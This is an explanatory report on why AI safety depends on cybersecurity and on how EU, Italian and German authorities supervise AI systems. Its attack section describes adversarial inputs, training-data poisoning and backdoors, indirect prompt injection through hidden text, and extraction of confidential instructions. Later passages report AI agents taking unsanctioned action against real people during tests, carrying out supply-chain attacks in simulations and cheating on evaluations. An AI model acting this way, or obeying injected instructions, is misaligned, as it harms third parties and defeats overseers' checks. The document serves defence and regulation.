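# Cybersecurity as a precondition for AI safety, and how national cyber agencies supervise it

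## What AI security covers and what national cyber agencies do

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems, their data and the computers they run on against people or programs that try to read, alter, misuse or disable them. It combines ordinary cybersecurity with newer research on how adversaries can fool programs that learn from data. National cyber agencies, the state bodies responsible for a country's civilian cybersecurity, do much of the public work in this field. They include Italy's ACN (National Cybersecurity Agency), Germany's BSI (Federal Office for Information Security) and the United Kingdom's NCSC (National Cyber Security Centre). Many such agencies can advise the makers and users of AI but cannot compel them to act. In 2025, however, Italian legislators treated cybersecurity as a precondition for AI and made the ACN the general inspector of AI systems.

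### An AI system from first data to latest update

A water company might want an AI system to set the hourly speeds of the pumps that lift water from its treatment works to tanks above the houses, so that the tanks stay full and the electricity bill stays low. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have written guidance for this kind of installation, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is equipment that monitors or moves physical things, such as pumps and valves. The AI close to such machinery is usually a predictive model, which takes in numbers like tank levels and the time of day and produces a forecast or a recommended speed. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are mostly used in the business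 offices.

The company first collects a few years of readings from pressure sensors, flow meters and tank gauges. Some of these instruments are decades old, and they come from different suppliers. If a gauge reads two percent high, everything built from its records will contain that error. Rare events are a harder problem, because the records may contain no burst main or large fire, when the pumps matter most. CISA and its partners mention both problems and also warn that a central store of operating data helps an intruder plan more precise damage.

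Next, the engineers train the model. A program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn its inputs into an output, until its forecasts match the historical record. The engineers then test the model on data they held back from training. Errors in the records affect how the trained model behaves, and so does a badly chosen target. If the engineers score the model on electricity cost alone, they will get a model that is good at saving electricity but not necessarily at anything else. Someone who can edit the records, or who supplies a ready-made model for the company to adapt, can also plant a fault deliberately.

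Deployment connects the model to live pumps. The connection may run through a supplier's cloud service, which can open a route from the internet into the control network and may respond too late for machines that need an immediate answer. Frequent false alarms wear operators down, and operators who rely on the system for years lose the skill of running the pumps by hand. CISA and its partners recommend testing away from live equipment first, and sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system persistent access to that network. They also recommend keeping a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, and having conventional automation or manual operation as a fallback.

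When the town changes, for example because a housing estate opens or a brewery closes, the forecasts get worse even though nobody has touched the software. Engineers call this drift. The usual fix is to retrain the model on recent data, which brings back all the risks of the training stage and produces an untested version. A supervisor with a clean test result from March has evidence only about the version tested then, not the retrained one.

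### Five words that people mix up

The same pumps can fail in several senses, and it helps to keep the words apart.

- Cybersecurity is the protection of a system, its data and its users against people or programs that try to read, alter, misuse or disable it. Specialists divide it into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot change it) and availability (they cannot stop the system from working).
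- Robustness is how well a system keeps working as intended when its inputs or surroundings change, by accident or by design.
- Reliability is how consistently a system does its job over time under the conditions its makers planned for.
- Resilience is the ability to withstand a fault or attack, limit the damage and recover. A company that can switch to manual pumping within minutes is resilient even if its AI is not very robust.
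- AI safety means keeping an AI system from causing serious harm, whether through error, misuse or its own unwanted behaviour.

The meaning of "safety" varies between documents. In their industrial guidance, CISA and its partners use the word only for physical safety, such as that of a dam or a chemical dosing line, so a reader should check which sense each document uses before comparing them.

Suppose a pressure sensor corrodes and falsely reports low pressure, so the model speeds up the pumps and a main bursts. This is a robustness failure, because one bad input was enough to produce a bad action, and also a safety failure if the burst hurt somebody. Cybersecurity did not fail, because nobody attacked the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue of attacks, excludes accidental faults of this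 kind.

Suppose an intruder on the sensor network sends the same false reading. The model receives the same number and the same main bursts, but this time there was also a security failure. The defences against corrosion and intrusion only partly overlap. A second sensor nearby would expose the corroded one, since two sensors rarely fail in the same way on the same day. But an intruder who can falsify one reading may well be able to falsify two, and can choose the night when doing so will cause the most damage.

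A system can also be secure and harmful. Suppose the engineers did train the model on electricity cost alone, and the trained model lets pressure drop overnight in the upper streets. Low pressure can draw dirty groundwater into a leaking pipe. There is no intruder, the sensors are accurate, the model consistently does what its training rewarded, and the access controls keep outsiders from changing it. Stronger security would not help, because the objective is at fault. Conversely, a thief who copies customers' consumption records breaches security without making the water supply less safe.

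### How attackers go about it

Five kinds of attack on AI systems matter most to a supervisor. Some closely resemble attacks on ordinary software, which cyber agencies already know how to deal with.

An attacker can make a working model err by altering its inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane and made a vision system mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. An attacker who knows the model's inner workings can calculate it, while one who can only send queries has to search by trial and error. Malformed inputs have long crashed ordinary programs, but a programmer can find the faulty line of code and patch it. The altered stop sign is a valid image that the model misreads because of statistical patterns it learned in training, so there is no faulty line to patch.

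Poisoning happens earlier, when someone inserts doctored examples into the training data. This may make the model worse overall, or it may create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular word or an unusual combination of sensor readings, and then does what the attacker chose. Poisoning a relatively small share of the data can be enough. The closest equivalent in ordinary software is malicious code that a supplier hides in a program, but reviewers can read code, while a model's backdoor is spread across its weights. A digital fingerprint can confirm that nobody changed the data on its way to the company, but not that the data was clean to begin with. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that detecting such flaws requires new methods in addition to the usual software scanning, and they cite research in which backdoors survived later safety training.

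Instructions hidden in content are a particular problem for language models. If the water company added one to read contractors' maintenance reports and draft the next day's pump schedule, somebody could write into a report, in white text on a white page, an instruction to take a pump out of service. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by NCSC technical director David C, gives the example of a CV whose hidden text tells a recruiter's system to approve the candidate.

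Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks nobody may ever fix the flaw completely. He advises designers to limit what the model can do, and passes on the rule that a model reading an outsider's text should have no more privileges than the outsider has. Under that rule, the company's assistant may draft a schedule but must have no means of sending it to the pumps. A jailbreak is a related attack in which the user words a request to get past the model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that keep it from harmful output or action.

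Other attackers query a model to extract information. They may work out whether a certain person's record was in the training data, or get a language model to repeat passages it has memorised. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models, when asked, revealed private details such as email addresses from text they had been given at rates above 8 percent. In other tests, a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60 percent of the confidential instructions that developers had given to certain models. A database thief usually has to get past access controls, but an attacker may need only permission to query a model. CISA and its partners describe a similar risk in industry, where pressure and flow readings that matter only briefly can persist in statistical form in a model trained on them.

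Of these attacks, stealing the model weights uses the most conventional method. The weights are files, and a thief can copy them by breaking into a server or bribing an employee. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying computers to traditional cybersecurity. A thief who copies the weights has the model and can use it to calculate attacks on the original, and later patches will not reach the stolen copy. Even without a break-in, researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models through carefully chosen queries.

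Cryptographers can prove that some ciphers will resist an attack under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that nobody has comparable proofs for the machine-learning methods in common use. The case for most defences is therefore that they have worked in tests so far, and any agency that vouches for an AI product has to rely largely on that evidence.

### Warning, advising and inspecting

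A cyber agency's most visible work is publishing alerts about flaws that criminals are exploiting and telling companies which patches to install. Agencies also write longer guidance on how to build or run systems, which other bodies pass on. One day after CISA and its partners published their guidance on industrial AI, WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, relayed it in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) and noted that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. Some agencies certify products after they or a laboratory they approve have tested them against a published standard. When an attack succeeds, a response team helps the victim find the intruder and restore service, and warns others who run the same software.

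Some agencies can also inspect companies and fine them. CISA and its partners state that following their guidance is voluntary, so the water company may ignore the advice about keeping a person in control of the pumps. An inspector with legal powers, by contrast, can demand the logs that show whether anybody was in control, visit the site, order a change and impose a penalty. The inspector needs a legal basis for each step and evidence that will hold up if the company appeals. The inspector also has to decide whether a particular product meets a particular requirement, rather than recommend good practice in general. If one agency both advises and inspects, a company that has just found an intruder in its network may hesitate to call it for fear of a fine.

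### The EU AI Act in outline

In the European Union, inspectors of AI systems work from the AI Act, in force since August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from nine banned practices, such as social scoring, down to systems with minimal or no risk. Among permitted systems, the strictest requirements apply to high-risk ones, which the Commission describes as safety components of certain regulated products, such products themselves, or systems with a listed use. Water supply is on the list, but only for safety components, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes. Under the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component, even if it is a pump controller meant only to save electricity. Keeping an engineer in the loop does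 not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to another law firm, Cuatrecasas. Before a high-risk system is sold or used, the provider or an outside body must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the legal requirements, including those of Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) counted 87 requirements for high-risk systems and found that only a minority directly address risks specific to AI. Most concern the provider's procedures and paperwork.

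Once a system is on the market, market surveillance authorities take over. These public bodies check products already on sale and can order corrections, withdrawal or fines. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can be used for many tasks and are built into many products. Only the European Commission supervises these models. Its AI Office also supervises certain systems built on them, and in 2026 European Union legislators specified its powers over those systems, including information requests, on-site inspections and fines. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, providers of general-purpose models have had obligations since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so an inspector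 could first apply them to the water company's pump controller in December 2027.

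## Why safe AI is said to depend on cybersecurity

Article 3 of the Italian Parliament's *LEGGE 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), usually cited as Law 132/2025, sets out what AI in Italy must respect, including fundamental rights, personal data, accuracy, equality between the sexes, human oversight, the prevention of harm and free democratic debate. Paragraph 6 makes cybersecurity an "essential precondition" for all of this, and requires it throughout the life cycle of AI systems and general-purpose models, in proportion to the risk. It also requires specific security controls so that systems can withstand attempts to alter their use, intended behaviour, performance or security settings. The paragraph does not specify who must provide this cybersecurity or these controls.

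Italian has one everyday word, *sicurezza*, for both safety and security, and it appears among the principles of Article 3. For the precondition, the legislators chose the narrower *cybersicurezza*, so paragraph 6 can fairly be read to mean that AI cannot be safe unless it is protected against attackers, although the paragraph applies just as much to privacy and equality.

### A precondition without a new duty

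Paragraph 6 adds no obligations to those already in EU law, because under paragraph 5 the law creates no duties beyond those in the EU AI Act. Article 1 also requires officials and courts to interpret the whole law in line with that Act. This limit came out of an exchange with the European Commission. *Law No. 132 of September 23, 2025*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, mentions a Commission opinion of September 2024 that asked for greater consistency with the AI Act. Another law firm, Baker Botts, traces the ban on extra duties to the Commission's scrutiny under TRIS, the procedure by which EU countries notify the Commission of draft technical rules before adopting them. It adds that the ban also applies to decrees that the Italian government issues under the law.

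The two firms differ on how much room this leaves. A&O Shearman thinks the Italian legislators raised the bar on transparency, controls, training and documentation, even for low-risk uses. That is plausible for the chapters on particular sectors, which require employers, for example, to tell their staff about AI systems at work. It is much less plausible for paragraph 6, which contains no measure, deadline or penalty that an inspector could enforce. An ACN inspector who finds a badly protected AI system has to look elsewhere for a security duty. Article 15 of the AI Act imposes one for high-risk systems. The Act may impose none for low-risk systems, though data protection or network security law might.

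The paragraph can still guide a court that has to interpret an unclear duty. Under Article 5 of the same law, the state is to steer public purchasing platforms so that buyers can favour models with high security standards, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to take security seriously. Article 6 excludes the ACN's own cybersecurity work for national security from the law's scope and leaves it to separate rules.

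### Who else makes the claim

Few other bodies state this dependence as strongly as the Italian legislators. The closest is probably the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and which tests the most advanced models, often before their launch. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a need for "robust security practices underpinning frontier AI development and research". The institute was writing about AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, rather than outside attackers. It had found agents acting against real people during a test, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its own controls, with help from the NCSC. Security in this sense includes containing the model as well as keeping intruders out.

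Cyber agencies tend to discuss AI as a reason to protect other systems. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. According to the news site Cybersecurity Italia, Nunzia Ciardi, the ACN's deputy director general, told Italian members of parliament in July 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model finds in minutes flaws that had stayed hidden for ten years. She warned that such flaws will need immediate repair even if no criminal or foreign state exploits them. She was giving evidence on a decree to adapt Italian law to the AI Act, but here she was more concerned with power stations and hospitals than with the safety of the AI systems her agency inspects.

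AI laboratories give a third version of the argument. OpenAI's safety overview of the GPT-6 Astra model covers defences against misuse alongside alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend. It reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at respecting "safety and security boundaries" and at staying within its authorised scope. If this framing is right, cybersecurity also depends on safe AI, since a model that ignores access limits is itself a security problem.

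### From the tested system to the running one

None of these bodies spells out the reasoning in full. A reasonable reconstruction has four steps.

1. A safety test describes one particular configuration: a set of weights together with the data, instructions, safeguards and tools that the testers had in front of them.
2. An attacker can change these parts without the provider's consent and sometimes without its knowledge.
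3. After such a change, the test result no longer describes what is running.
4. So anybody who relies on the test result is also relying on the security that keeps the running system the same as the tested one.

The same model weights can make quite different products, depending on what surrounds them, such as safeguards against misuse. Before AISI tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network, it switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not describe the versions in public use.

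There is also good evidence for the second step. Work that AISI published in October 2025 with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that poisoning training data may be easier than researchers had believed. Safeguards are improving, but AISI's testers found a way past those of every system they tried, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. The time they needed to find a general-purpose bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

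The third step needs some care, because attacks differ in when they happen. The step holds exactly if an intruder edits the weights or turns off a filter after the test. A jailbreak changes neither the weights nor the filters. It is an unusual input, and a thorough test would have included inputs like it. With poisoned training data, the backdoor was already there on the day of the test, but the testers never hit the trigger. In both of these cases the test described the running system, but incompletely. If a thief copies the model, the provider's own system still behaves as tested, but the test result never applied to the thief's copy, which may run without any safeguards.

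### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how much can depend on the fourth step. Suppose that a system causes harm in 0.1 percent of uses when it is intact, and that this is what the testers measured. When an attacker has compromised it, it causes harm in 50 percent of uses. Suppose also that 2 percent of all uses meet a compromised system. The total rate of harm is then

(0.98 × 0.1%) + (0.02 × 50%) = 0.098% + 1% ≈ 1.1%

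or about eleven times the figure in the test report. Nearly all of the harm comes from the 2 percent. The table varies the numbers while keeping the 50 percent fixed.

| Invented case | Harm when intact | Uses that meet a compromised system | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| The example above | 0.1% | 2% | 1.1% |
| Developers make the model ten times safer | 0.01% | 2% | 1.0% |
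| Better security halves the compromises | 0.1% | 1% | 0.6% |
| A bad model with perfect security | 5% | 0% | 5% |

In the third row, the developers' impressive improvement barely changes the total. Halving the number of compromises helps far more. With these figures, attacks cause more harm than ordinary faults once more than about one use in 500 involves a compromised system.

An average like this also doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. Two percent of uses could mean a few unlucky customers every day, or it could mean that an attacker alters a model on a central server and everybody uses the altered version for about a week of the year. The second pattern is worse for a hospital or a water company, which can cope with occasional errors but not with a week of them.

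The weak point of the calculation is the 2 percent. Testers can estimate the intact rate by running the system many times, but this doesn't work for the compromised share, which depends on who wants to attack, how capable they are and how well a particular company defends itself. Any of these can change after the test.

### Does every AI system need it?

The four steps show that security is necessary for relying on a test, but not that it is necessary for being safe. An insecure system that nobody attacks is as safe as an otherwise identical system with strong defences. If a gardener runs a small watering model on a computer with no internet connection, the compromised share is close to zero and the tested figure still holds. "Essential precondition" is too strong for that case, and the Italian legislators softened it themselves by asking for security in proportion to risk.

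However, a system should not be exempted just because it seems to have no enemies. Many attackers look for whatever is easy to break into and only then work out what it is worth. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026. The agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. It also warned 8,500 organisations that they might have been compromised. These figures count attacks on organisations, not AI systems, so they cannot supply the missing 2 percent, but they do suggest that being unimportant is a poor defence. Among large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began through one of four common routes, such as deceptive emails or the misuse of a valid account, and all four are open at companies of every kind.

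It is better to ask whether an attacker could reach a system, and what the system could do once altered, than who would want to attack it. The watering model poses little risk on either count if the gardener trained it at home. If the gardener downloaded it from a stranger, someone could have tampered with it before it reached the offline computer.

### Secure and still unsafe

The last row of the table covers systems that cause harm without any intruder, such as the pump model trained only on electricity cost. Bias is the same kind of fault, because a recruitment model trained on biased records will discriminate however well it is secured. This is a problem for a law that lists equality among the principles cybersecurity is supposed to guarantee.

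Recent systems have behaved in more alarming ways. AISI paused testing after an incident in a cyber challenge that it ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, with no outside attacker involved. The institute also reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software or services that others rely on. OpenAI, however, has stated that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. Both findings could be right, since the two organisations used different tests and a model can improve overall while getting worse in one respect. A supervisor should still be wary of a single summary score for alignment.

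The intact rate can also be wrong even if nobody touches the system after testing, because a model can cheat on the test. In July 2026 AISI wrote that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If cheating has produced a wrong figure, security can keep the system as it was when tested, but it can't correct the figure.

### Open weights

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal them, and any user can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. Critics can argue that if cybersecurity were a precondition for safety, no open-weight model could be safe, yet companies and researchers use such models every day without serious harm. An organisation can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can alter it.

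The reply is that a published model and a system built on it need different protection. For example, a hospital that uses an open-weight model to sort referral letters doesn't need to hide the weights, but it has good reason to prevent tampering with its own copy, the model's instructions and the incoming letters. Cybersecurity is therefore still a precondition for the safety of the hospital's system, but only as protection against tampering. It is not a precondition for the safety of copies held by others, which depends on what the model is able to do.

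Developers can try to limit this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI studied the approach in open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it was effective and selective but might not last if somebody trained the model further. The reply is therefore convincing for models with modest abilities and less so for stronger ones.

Open-weight models may limit what protecting closed models achieves. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests. The institute cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will also match the more recent jumps in ability. If they do, a laboratory that guards its weights perfectly will only delay the public availability of comparable abilities by some months. That is a weaker benefit than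 the word "precondition" suggests, though still a useful one if defenders repair their systems in that time.

### Secrecy

A developer can also cite security as a reason, or an excuse, to deny outside researchers access to its weights, training data or test records. The danger from attackers is often real, but outside researchers find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. Secrecy also weakens the case for most defences, which rests on tests, because fewer people can run those tests. In the example, better security might lower the 2 percent while making the 0.1 percent harder to check.

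Defenders of security answer that some outsiders can examine a model closely without its weights being released to everyone. AISI tests models with their safeguards off, which the public cannot do, and publishes its findings. It has also worked with the NCSC on adapting vulnerability disclosure, in which an outsider reports a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before anyone publishes the details.

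Controlled access is a good reply to the secrecy objection only if somebody independent has a dependable right to it. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary, and a company can usually withdraw what it grants voluntarily. Governments can also interrupt access. According to Cybersecurity Italia, the ACN opened talks with Anthropic about the Mythos model, but they broke off when US restrictions kept non-Americans from certain systems and resumed only after the restrictions ended. If a national cyber agency can lose contact with a developer in this way, a university group has little recourse.

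### How strong attackers are now

The strength of the whole argument depends on what attackers can do, and the most striking recent measurement of this comes from a test whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026. The institute built a simulated network, called Zero Energy, for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research areas with strong login controls, protected internal traffic and automated security software. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. The designers left no way in that they knew of, although they had deliberately left one in earlier simulations. Each model started without login credentials and had a single goal, to gain administrative control of the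 research area.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

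Progress has been fast. The first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company, Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April. It failed another simulation that included industrial equipment, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the attempt gave little evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

The Zero Energy test has important limits, and AISI lists many of them itself:

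- The models ran without their safeguards, which an attacker using the public versions would first have to get past.
- No human or AI defenders were watching the network or responding to alarms.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. In effect they began inside the building, although without keys.
- The testers had turned off one built-in Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
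- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a company today.

Some of the test's conditions made the task easier than a real attack, but others may have made it harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), because bigger budgets, better tools or a human partner could improve them. Haigh does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He does think it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some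 share of British company networks unaided.

Separate tests also found improvement but showed more of what remains difficult for AI models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra on challenges rated easy, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the ratings are evidently a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI model.

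In practice, attacks by criminals and hostile states are less spectacular. In late November 2026, a week before the AISI results, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. According to the agency's account in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. They worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and spent little. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this may change if the tools' makers start to care about stealth. The agency learns of many attacks from the victims, so it is probably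 already missing quiet ones.

The two accounts are consistent if most attackers still use weaker models than those in the AISI test. Attackers are unlikely to rely on weaker models for long. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, and nobody can switch off a copy without safeguards that runs on an attacker's own computer. The high-risk rules of the AI Act begin to apply in December 2027. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and an inspector could reasonably apply that advice to the security file of an AI system.

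## Deciding which authority supervises an AI system in the EU

The AI Act requires member states to have certain kinds of authority but lets them choose which bodies take on the roles, so the same product can be supervised by a cyber agency in Italy and a telecoms regulator in Germany. Every state needs at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments. A state with several market surveillance authorities must name one of them as its single point of contact. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a public guide to the Act, describes a third group, the authorities that protect fundamental rights, which can demand a provider's documents but do not police the market.

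### Four questions, in order

1. **Is it a general-purpose model or a system?** The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, whatever country they come from. National authorities supervise most systems, meaning finished products such as a pump controller or a customer-service chatbot. The main exception, in Article 75 of the Act, is a system whose provider also made the general-purpose model inside it. The AI Office supervises many of those itself.
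2. **What is it for?** The use largely determines whether a system is high-risk. High-risk systems for police work, border control, courts and elections also need a supervisor as independent as a data protection authority.
3. **Which sector is it in?** Financial supervisors normally take the high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their regulated business. If the AI is part of a product with its own EU safety law, such as a lift or a medical device, the authority that already checks those products usually has a role.
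4. **Which country is it in?** A market surveillance authority is responsible for what companies sell or use on its territory. National law may add further branches, for example for public bodies. The EU's own institutions answer to the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

An early answer can make the later questions irrelevant, which is why the order matters.

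### A pump controller, a credit scorer and a language model

The water company's pump controller is built around a small predictive model, so the AI Office does not supervise it. In Italy the ACN does, because the controller is high-risk as a safety component in water supply and is not used in policing or finance. According to Key4biz's *AI Act, ecco i poteri e i compiti di AgID e ACN*, the ACN will also keep the national register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. The controller's provider will therefore have dealt with the agency before any inspection.

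In Germany, the same controller normally falls under the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways. PCtipp's *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt die KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* mentions critical infrastructure among the agency's new responsibilities, which it took on when the KI-MIG, Germany's AI market surveillance law, came into force on 29 July 2026. But under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), authorities of the Länder, the German federal states, supervise AI that the states' own public bodies sell or use. A waterworks that a town runs itself may well count as one of these bodies. Who inspects it could then depend on its legal form, even though that doesn't affect the risk of a burst main.

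A system that scores private customers for loans is also high-risk. In Italy, the central bank, Banca d'Italia, supervises it, while two other financial supervisors, CONSOB and IVASS, cover securities and insurance. In Germany, the federal financial supervisor, BaFin, is responsible for it, even if the bank's main supervisor is the European Central Bank.

A different authority may supervise the bank's other AI systems. The June 2026 draft of the Italian implementing decree, the Governo italiano's *Schema di decreto legislativo*, limits the Banca d'Italia to high-risk systems used in lending and other financial services. The ACN would supervise a bank's lower-risk systems, in cooperation with the financial supervisors. Under the draft, the ACN would therefore supervise a customer chatbot, and probably also a tool that sorts job applications. In Germany, BaFin's remit covers any AI directly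 connected with a supervised firm's regulated financial business, whatever its risk level, so it would supervise the chatbot if customers used it to apply for loans. The Bundesnetzagentur would supervise the recruitment tool.

The AI Office supervises frontier language models, meaning the most capable models of their day. It is harder to determine who supervises a system built on one. Suppose a water company buys an assistant that reads contractors' reports and drafts pump schedules, and that a small Italian software firm built it on another company's model. Italy's national cybersecurity agency, the ACN, supervises the assistant, while the AI Office still supervises the model inside it. If an ACN inspector found that the assistant obeyed instructions hidden in a report, the agency could make the software firm restrict what the assistant can do, but it could not make the model's developer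 retrain the model.

| What needs supervising | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Pump controller, private water company | ACN | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Pump controller, a town's own waterworks | ACN | Possibly a state authority |
| Bank's credit scorer | Banca d'Italia | BaFin |
| Bank's recruitment tool | Probably ACN | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Face recognition for police | Data protection authority | Independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur, or a state authority for state police |
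| Frontier language model | AI Office | AI Office |

A system on sale in both countries can have two supervisors at once. If a German authority finds a fault that extends beyond Germany, it must inform the Commission and the other member states through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.

### Italy's division of labour

Law 132/2025 named two national AI authorities, the ACN and AgID, the Agency for Digital Italy. Legislative Decree 179/2026 set out their detailed powers a year later and has been in force since 23 October 2026, according to Lavori Pubblici's *D.Lgs. 179/2026* (2026). AgID is the notifying authority. The ACN is the single point of contact and the general market surveillance authority, so it supervises every system that the AI Act or the decree does not assign to another authority. Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* describes the result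 as a coordinated system with several centres of authority and the two agencies at its operational core.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, has a much smaller role. In its July 2026 opinion on the draft, it noted that it would be a market surveillance authority only for the systems in Article 74(8) of the AI Act, which are those for policing, borders, justice and elections (Garante Privacy, 2026). It keeps its ordinary powers over personal data. If a recruitment system mishandles applicants' records, the Garante could therefore act under data protection law and the ACN under the AI Act.

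Many cases will involve more than one authority, and the draft left much of the detail to agreements between them. The ACN and the product safety authorities were to carry out joint inspections of products that fall under both kinds of law. All the market surveillance authorities were to agree on how to share information and respond quickly to serious incidents. A committee at the Prime Minister's office can give common guidance on these agreements. Until the authorities have signed them, a company with a complicated product would be wise to ask the ACN, as the contact point, to state in writing which authority is responsible.

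### What German law leaves to the BSI

The BSI's view of security is close to that of the Italian legislators. In evidence to the German parliament in March 2026, BSI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), the agency welcomed the bill's treatment of cybersecurity as the foundation of trustworthy AI. It was nevertheless content with a supporting role, which has four main parts under the KI-MIG:

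- When the BSI suspects that a high-risk system fails the Act's cybersecurity requirements, it informs the responsible market surveillance authority. That authority decides whether to act and later tells the BSI what it found.
- The BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur jointly write the criteria for checking those requirements. BaFin writes its own for financial firms, with the agreement of both.
- The BSI authorises the outside bodies that assess high-risk biometric systems, such as face recognition. Germany's national accreditation body evaluates and monitors them.
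- The BSI contributes to European guidelines and technical standards on the cybersecurity of AI.

The Bundesnetzagentur's new coordination centre can also call in the BSI on difficult cases. But the powers to demand documents, enter premises and order corrections belong to the market surveillance authorities, and the BSI is not one of them under this law.

The BSI holds even this role only until Germany names an authority under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of products with digital parts. The KI-MIG then assigns the role to that authority. The BSI is an obvious candidate, and little would change if it were chosen. If the government chose another body, the BSI would lose its formal part in AI supervision except where others asked for its help.

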